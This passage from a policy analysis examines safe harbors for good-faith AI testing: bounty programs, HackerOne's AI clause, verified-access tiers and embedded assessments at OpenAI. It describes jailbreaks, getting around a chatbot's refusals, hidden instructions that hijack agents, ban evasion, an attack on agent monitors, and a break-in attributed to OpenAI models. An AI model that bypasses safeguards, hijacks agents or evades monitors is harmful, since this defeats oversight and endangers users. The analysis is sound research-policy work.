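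Under the clause, a tester may fall outside good faith if she withholds her findings until she is paid, causes unnecessary damage, takes sensitive data or copies the system to build a competing product. The last item distinguishes research from commercial distillation. A student who trains a small model on a chatbot's answers to study how bias spreads isn't building a competitor, though she would be wise to ask first, as the clause recommends in unclear cases.

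The protection applies to research "reported to us while this program is active", so a tester may not be protected until she submits a report, and it's unclear whether she is protected if she finds nothing to report. HackerOne probably did not intend such a narrow reading, since its guidance warns companies against making protection depend on terms that researchers accept when they submit a report. A careful tester could still report her negative results.

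Like the security clause, the AI clause contains no promise about accounts.

HackerOne turns its security clause on by default for new programs, but companies have to opt in to the AI clause. After that, only HackerOne's staff can turn it off, which makes it harder for a company to drop the protection during a dispute. Adopters get a badge on their program page, but HackerOne named no adopters in its announcement, and there appears to be no public list. The announcement did name Anthropic as a customer. However, Anthropic uses its own wording in its May 2026 bounty policy, and its setting for the AI clause is blank. No major chatbot developer appears to have adopted the clause by early December 2026.

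### What the companies' own bounties cover

OpenAI and Anthropic both reward outsiders for finding flaws, but they mostly exclude jailbreaks from the programs open to everyone. OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March for flaws that could cause harm but are not security vulnerabilities. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a separate bounty on biological risks into a permanent private program. That program pays for universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat the safeguards across a set of dangerous questions.

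The table also draws on OpenAI's (2025) policy for security flaws and Anthropic's current bounty policy. The figures for average rewards come from the technology news site DIGIT, which reported them a few days after the safety bounty opened.

| Program | Jailbreaks and harmful outputs | Who may take part | Rewards | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security flaws | Excluded from its policy on security flaws | The public | $591 on average over three months | No publicity while OpenAI works on a fix |
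| OpenAI, safety bounty | Jailbreaks excluded, other direct harm to users considered case by case | The public | $500 on average for the first two | Follows the security bounty's rules, with additions |
| OpenAI, biological risks | Universal jailbreaks only | Accepted applicants | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Nondisclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, public bounty | Excluded, but reports welcome by email | The public, except people under sanctions | Vary, with $100 for some minor reports | No disclosure before Anthropic's written confirmation |

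SecurityWeek reported the link between the rules of OpenAI's safety and security bounties.

In 2025, Anthropic offered invited testers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. When that program ended in May, the testers moved on to the classifiers that protected Claude Opus 4, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). Google's reward program accepts reports in three of its four categories of prompt attack. Microsoft has a safe harbor for its bounties, but its Copilot code of conduct still bans jailbreaking.

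OpenAI's safety bounty focuses on agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf. For example, it covers hidden instructions that hijack someone else's agent at least half the time. That threshold makes reports easier to check, but it excludes some serious flaws. An instruction that worked 2% of the time would still hijack about 200 agents if an attacker emailed it to 10,000 people.

The bounty also covers ways to evade suspensions and bans. To prove such a flaw, a tester might have to return after OpenAI had banned her. Power Ventures was held liable under US hacking law for that conduct, so she should get explicit permission first.

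OpenAI does not pay for jailbreaks that only make a model rude or reveal information anyone could find with a search engine, and it has a reasonable case for this. If 10,000 people each submitted one, and a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each, the reviews would take 2,500 hours. That is a reason to limit payment, but a company could still protect all good-faith testing while paying only for the flaws it most wants to hear about.

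Instead, both companies reserve their large rewards for jailbreaks found by people they have selected. OpenAI also chooses applicants for a network of outside red-teamers and assigns them to tests it commissions. Some work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

### A wrong answer about painkillers

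Suppose a pharmacist with no connection to any AI company asks a chatbot 200 questions that patients have asked her. Fourteen of the answers (7%) describe ibuprofen as safe for people taking the blood thinner warfarin, though the combination can cause serious bleeding. She hasn't bypassed any safeguard. She wants to tell the company and then publish her results.

If a researcher tests ChatGPT with questions about drug interactions, her questions may count as unsolicited safety testing. If it gets wrong an interaction that can cause bleeding, she could submit the flaw to OpenAI's safety bounty, which considers flaws outside its main categories if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. Bleeding is harm, but OpenAI might decide that a model that sometimes gets drug interactions wrong has no specific fix. She would learn whether her work was in scope only after she had done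 it.

OpenAI's earlier safe harbor for "academic model safety research", if it still applies, might protect her from a lawsuit if she worked at a university. It would be less useful to a pharmacist in a shop and would not stop OpenAI from closing her account. On its disclosure page, OpenAI welcomes "hackers acting in good faith" but puts the detailed rules on its bounty page.

She seems fairly free to publish. OpenAI asks people not to publicize security flaws while it works on a fix, but that policy excludes model behavior, so the request does not cover a wrong answer about ibuprofen. If she entered the safety bounty, she would also have to follow its rules.

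If the chatbot is Claude, her testing probably doesn't break the anti-circumvention clause, because she asked ordinary questions. The same is true of Google's and Microsoft's clauses. But Anthropic's bounty excludes harmful content and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Anthropic promises not to sue over research done "in accordance with this Policy", so the promise probably doesn't protect her. For the same reason, she probably isn't bound by the rule against disclosing a vulnerability before Anthropic confirms it in writing.

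She can still email her findings to Anthropic, although its bounty policy and its voluntary commitments page give different addresses for safety issues. Neither page promises a reward for such an email.

HackerOne's AI clause would improve her position at any of these companies. A dangerous answer is an unintended outcome, so her testing would be authorized once she reported it. The clause doesn't restrict publication, though a company's own program rules might. The clause also doesn't change which systems a program covers, so she would have to check that the chatbot was covered.

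Suppose the chatbot refuses to discuss doses, and the pharmacist gets around the refusal to see what it would tell a determined patient. Anthropic would welcome her report of the jailbreak, but its usage policy forbids the test unless she had authorization. She could argue that a company that asks for reports of jailbreaks has implicitly permitted people to look for them, but it would be safer to ask before she started.

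### Other companies, prosecutors and legislators

A company can make promises only for itself. OpenAI's safety bounty covers MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, but testers must obey the terms of whoever owns the tools. If a tester connects ChatGPT to a calendar run by another company, OpenAI's permission doesn't protect her from that company. HackerOne's clause has the same limit.

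Longpre and colleagues also warned that a company's safe harbor protects researchers from civil claims but not from criminal charges, such as those over illegal outputs. They therefore wanted governments to issue guidelines and, where appropriate, safe harbors of their own.

Governments have done little to protect good-faith AI research. HackerOne pressed the Justice Department to explain how its 2022 policy on good-faith research applies to AI. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". She thought companies should meanwhile do the kind of groundwork that had persuaded the department to protect security researchers.

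State legislators have focused on developers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), published by disclose.io, found no safe harbor for security research done with AI in any of ten state bills on advanced AI. A Michigan bill, for example, would make large developers plan for a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" (a large general-purpose AI model). It would put no duty on a researcher who uses a chatbot to sort the results of a security scan. But her requests may look like an attacker's, and a developer with a legal duty to prevent attacks has more reason to block her.

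### Bans that ignore the promise

A safe harbor doesn't stop software from banning a researcher's account unless somebody connects the two. Anthropic's public bounty already requires participants to open their test accounts with an email address issued by HackerOne and to add their HackerOne username to their requests, so that Anthropic can investigate their reports. The software could use the same information to send a flagged account to a reviewer before banning it.

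A fraudster could copy someone else's username into his requests, so the email address would be better evidence. But even a genuine address shows only that the person has joined HackerOne, so a reviewer would still have to read the conversations. Identifying testers this way also conflicts with the anonymous reporting that Longpre and Appel recommend, since a company can't spare a tester's account without knowing which one is hers.

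The 2024 proposal would correct mistakes by restoring researchers' accounts, which works well only if appeals are quick. A researcher with a paper due in two weeks gains little from getting her account back in three. She may also need the conversations in the closed account to prove that she followed the rules, so she should keep her own copies.

### Secrecy in return for protection

Under Anthropic's public bounty, researchers may not even reveal that a vulnerability exists until the company confirms it in writing. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. But the rule sets no deadline, so a company that was slow to reply could delay a paper indefinitely. The 2024 proposal would usually let researchers disclose after 90 days.

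Anthropic also reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher acted in good faith, the power that Longpre and colleagues most wanted companies to give up. It does presume good faith in people who follow its guidelines. Still, if Anthropic didn't answer a researcher and she annoyed the company by publishing early, the company would decide whether she kept her protection.

OpenAI's bounty on biological risks requires more secrecy, with much stronger justification, because a published method could help someone make a weapon. But OpenAI could safely publish how many testers tried, how many succeeded and how long it took to fix what they found. Depending on its wording, a nondisclosure agreement could also stop a tester from warning another developer whose model has the same flaw.

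The secrecy probably affects who applies. An independent tester may be happy to take $50,000 and say nothing, but a doctoral student who needs publications to finish her degree may prefer an open-weight model that she can write about freely.

### Conditions for a stronger promise

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer to combining a legal and a technical safe harbor. Companies sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must avoid harm, such as deliberately disrupting the service, and follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The promise covers only evaluators of the most serious risks, such as help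 with biological weapons, so it would give the pharmacist little protection.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes protection for independent researchers and for professional auditors with access to a company's confidential information. An auditor is usually much smaller than the company it examines, and it might turn down the riskiest systems for fear of being sued if a critical report lowered the company's share price.

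The proposed safe harbors would protect testers from lawsuits and account suspensions if they followed published rules, disclosed flaws responsibly, did not misuse sensitive information and broke no other law. In a dispute, the tester would have to show that she had met these conditions. This is stricter than Anthropic's presumption of good faith, but the company would not necessarily decide whether she had met them. Developers could offer most of this protection immediately by publishing permission to test and a promise not to retaliate.

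Brundage and colleagues are more cautious about laws that limit liability, because an injured person could end up with nobody to sue. Suppose an auditor approves a medical chatbot without testing it on drug interactions, and a patient who trusted its advice about ibuprofen nearly bleeds to death. If one law protected the developer for passing an audit, and another protected the auditor for acting in good faith, the patient would get nothing from either. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only auditors who followed established best practices, and an auditor of a medical chatbot could hardly claim to have done so without checking how it handled common drugs.

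## Verified access in place of silent tolerance

AI providers have begun to offer verified access to some customers, vetting them and then relaxing some of the safeguards that block everyone else. Like an auditor with a contract, these customers know in advance what the provider allows.

Penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to report weaknesses, used to ask chatbots for attack code and hope that the filter missed the request and no reviewer objected. Better filters ended that arrangement, because lenient staff cannot help a tester whose request is blocked. By April 2026, Anthropic was approving security professionals for adjusted safeguards. Its form, *Cyber Use Case*, invited applications from people who believed the filters were blocking legitimate work.

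### The Cyber Verification Program step by step

The program had one level of access until October 2026, when Anthropic divided it into three. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page that sets out the rules.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analyzing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, writing attack tools | Testing power grids, flight systems or bank transfers |
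| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

A bug bounty hunter who works alone needs a paid plan to join. She describes her work in an online portal and shows a passport or other government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. She can get only Defense Access, so Claude will help her confirm that a flaw is real but may still refuse to develop an attack that uses it.

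A penetration testing firm can apply for Red Team Access with one recognized proof in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalog of security flaws. A small firm without such a proof must, among other things, have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. The firm also has to attest that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices. The approval covers only work on the firm's own systems. It needs a second approval for client work, which is presumably most of its business.

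Membership changes only the cybersecurity safeguards. The biology filters stay the same, the usage policy still applies in full, and no tier permits extortion or denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic. Anthropic (2026) told one approved member by email that it would continue to block ransomware development whatever the member's status. Some mistaken blocks are likely, and members can contest them through a form.

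In return, Anthropic monitors members closely. It normally requires them to accept data retention, and by default staff must be able to review what the automated systems flag. Some organizations that already have an exemption from data retention can keep that exemption.

Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, "in our sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to give up much the same power in safe harbors. A firm that serves clients without the second approval can also lose access. If a company exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

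Anthropic publishes its target times but no count of applicants, approvals or refusals. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish an approval rate. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described an applicant whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved three hours later. That was in the program's first months, but Anthropic now warns that high demand is delaying decisions on Red Team Access.

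### Biology, and OpenAI's version

Anthropic's usage policy also names a Life Sciences Verification Program, with its own eligibility criteria. The need is similar, since a laboratory that alters a harmless virus to deliver a gene therapy may ask some of the same questions as a weapon maker. When Anthropic offered grants for rare disease research in 2026, it told applicants that projects likely to trigger its biology filters "may be eligible for exemptions".

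OpenAI verifies security professionals through its trusted access program. On November 5, 2026, it announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity agents, according to OpenAI's *Safety* news page. Offering a separate model lets a provider keep strict safeguards on the model everyone uses and decide who gets the specialized one.

### Using a model and testing it

These programs mostly let people use a model for risky work rather than test the model itself. Anthropic's cyber program covers a member's own code, products and infrastructure, as well as bug bounty work within each bounty's rules. A member who wants to jailbreak Claude still needs separate authorization, as a hobbyist does.

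Members can easily miss the difference. Sunglasses, an open-source security project that Anthropic approved in April 2026, publishes scored tests of how Claude handles security requests. It interprets its approval as "a narrow, authorized path to evaluate frontier model behavior". The tests probably don't violate the usage policy anyway, because recording which requests Claude answers doesn't bypass anything. But membership would be a poor defense if Sunglasses tried to defeat the blocks that remain.

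Verified access can also spoil a test. Suppose a doctoral student wants to know how often Claude's safeguards fail to stop phishing emails. Anthropic approves her and relaxes the filters, and Claude writes 60 of the 100 emails she requests. That result shows how the system treats vetted professionals, but a criminal with an ordinary account might have got only 12. To measure the protection the public gets, she needs an ordinary account and permission to attack its safeguards.

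### Examiners inside OpenAI

Companies have usually given that kind of permission to organizations they invite. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. Embedded assessments go further, because the examiners usually work in the company's offices and see internal systems, staff and documents.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. A second assessment followed at OpenAI, whose models had been responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, investigated on site for six days but could not query the model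 involved.

In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for the others.

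| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some published |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run based on rewards | METR sets the priorities within agreed access |
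| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December |

Apollo Research may criticize OpenAI, but it can't always publish its evidence. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that staff had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions.

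Transluce faces a broader restriction. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models. Those may be the results the public most needs, since a company's internal models can be more capable than the ones it sells. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in principles it published in September, also asked outside assessors to give it time to fix the problems they find before they publish.

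If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce goes first to its contact at the company and then to executives and the same committee. It can also approach the committee directly. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but nobody outside OpenAI's structure has the final say.

OpenAI's protocol includes conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which typically restrict where a person may work after an assignment. OpenAI also approves individual Transluce employees and can screen them for conflicts. Transluce accepts computing, equipment and workspace, but no payment. Goodfire is a more awkward case because Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that it turned down OpenAI's interest in buying it for over $5 billion, and he thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work.

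Disclosure rules are less useful against an assessor's wish to be invited back. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while negotiating access for the second, so it has a reason to be tactful even if nobody at OpenAI asks it to be.

### How far the pilots fall short

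Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company would have to give a specific reason for each refusal. It would also publish a plan for responding to their recommendations. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

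The pilots most resemble this design in how they handle redaction. Charnock and colleagues would also let a company remove sensitive information but not unfavorable findings, and would have the evaluator say whether a removal affected the conclusions. On access, OpenAI can decline Transluce's requests, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI some reason to grant them.

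The pilots are much weaker on time and on contact with staff. Six weeks is short for an outsider who first has to learn how the company works. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages on Slack. She said employees "help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself writes that its access is not "employee-like".

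Still, these terms improve on some earlier ones. When METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in October 2026, Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). But readers must trust a company more when it holds a veto, because they would never see a review that it blocked. They can at least see Apollo Research's complaints about missing evidence.

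Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published about seven weeks before Apollo's own pilot, warned that such assessments "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in development decisions. None of the publication rules can ensure that the findings carry weight in those decisions.

### Exceptions for governments

Verified access leaves the usage policy as it is, but a government customer may be able to negotiate a different one. Anthropic writes that it may adapt its restrictions to such a customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges that the contract and safeguards would adequately limit the harm. An agency could in principle get permission for something that every tier of the cyber program forbids. The policy doesn't list existing exceptions, so critics can debate the principle of granting them but not the individual contracts.

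The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company takes "a more cautious approach" to private organizations whose customers are mostly military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies, because they may pass the capabilities on. An agency that negotiates directly with Anthropic could therefore end up with more freedom than the contractor it hires.

The US government also helps choose the private users, since Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with it. That makes sense for tests on an American power grid, but a European grid operator might not like a foreign government helping to decide whether the operator may test its own equipment.

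### Who gains and who loses

Verified access gives an approved tester a clear statement of what her tier allows, which her client and her lawyer can read. Silent tolerance gives them nothing to check. Verification also makes misuse riskier, because someone who has shown a passport can lose much more than a $20 throwaway account. Impostors can still get approved with stolen or borrowed identities, which is one reason to monitor people after approval.

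Members should also face fewer wrongful blocks, though Anthropic hasn't published how many fewer. A better filter can reduce wrongful blocks without requiring anyone to apply. In August 2026, Anthropic updated the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and in its tests the model switched users to a weaker one about 85% less often, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). That helps a patient trying to understand a lab result, who is unlikely to join a verification program to ask about it.

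Researchers who work under a pseudonym lose the most from verified access. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares the cyber program to banks' identity checks on customers, and observes that offensive security research can no longer come from an anonymous account. Some people have good reasons for anonymity. For example, an employee who studies security flaws in her spare time may fear her employer's reaction.

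Newcomers may need a record of public work to get the tools that would help them build one. AppSec Santa inferred from the early approvals that Anthropic looks for public work tied to an organization, such as published flaws or conference talks. That inference may be too strong for Defense Access, since Anthropic invites individuals to apply, but it fits Red Team Access better. Two talented graduates who start a testing firm would have to find and publish a flaw without the tools their established competitors use, or wait a year.

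Foreign researchers may fail verification for reasons unrelated to their record. Anthropic considers an organization's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the organization to hand over access. The concern is reasonable, since an honest company can't always refuse its government. But hospitals in countries where that risk is high also need researchers to find flaws in their systems before criminals do, and those researchers may have to use an open-weight model instead.

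### Does the door close on everyone else?

A provider may have less reason to be lenient once good users can identify themselves, even if nobody at the company becomes less sympathetic. In the earlier invented example, the provider had a financial reason to be lenient, because banning all 100 flagged accounts, which belonged to 85 hobbyists, 5 researchers and 10 fraudsters, would have left it $5,275 worse off.

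Now suppose the five researchers and ten of the hobbyists join a verification program. The provider still gains $10,700 from banning the fraudsters, but it loses only $10,125 on the 75 remaining hobbyists, so a blanket ban leaves it $575 better off. Checking each account would still pay better, but a provider without enough reviewers no longer has a financial reason to avoid a blanket ban. The 75 hobbyists are now at greater risk of being banned because other people got verified, even though their own behavior hasn't changed.

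It is hard to tell whether this is happening. Anthropic's bans rose sharply in the first half of 2026, when it was already approving applicants for the cyber program, but fake accounts may explain most of the rise. Even without a verification program, the company would probably have cut off the suspected bioweapon researchers whose case Tom's Guide reported in September.

Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology filters for everybody, and it still lets all users review code and patch known flaws without applying for access. Both facts are evidence against this, but they concern what the filters block. A company could relax its filters while becoming stricter with people who deliberately get around them.

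A better test would compare Anthropic's treatment of unverified accounts before and after October 2026, when it introduced the three tiers. If Anthropic began to ban more of these accounts for the same confirmed conduct, while its treatment of biology users stayed the same, the new program would be a likely cause. Only Anthropic has the records for this comparison.
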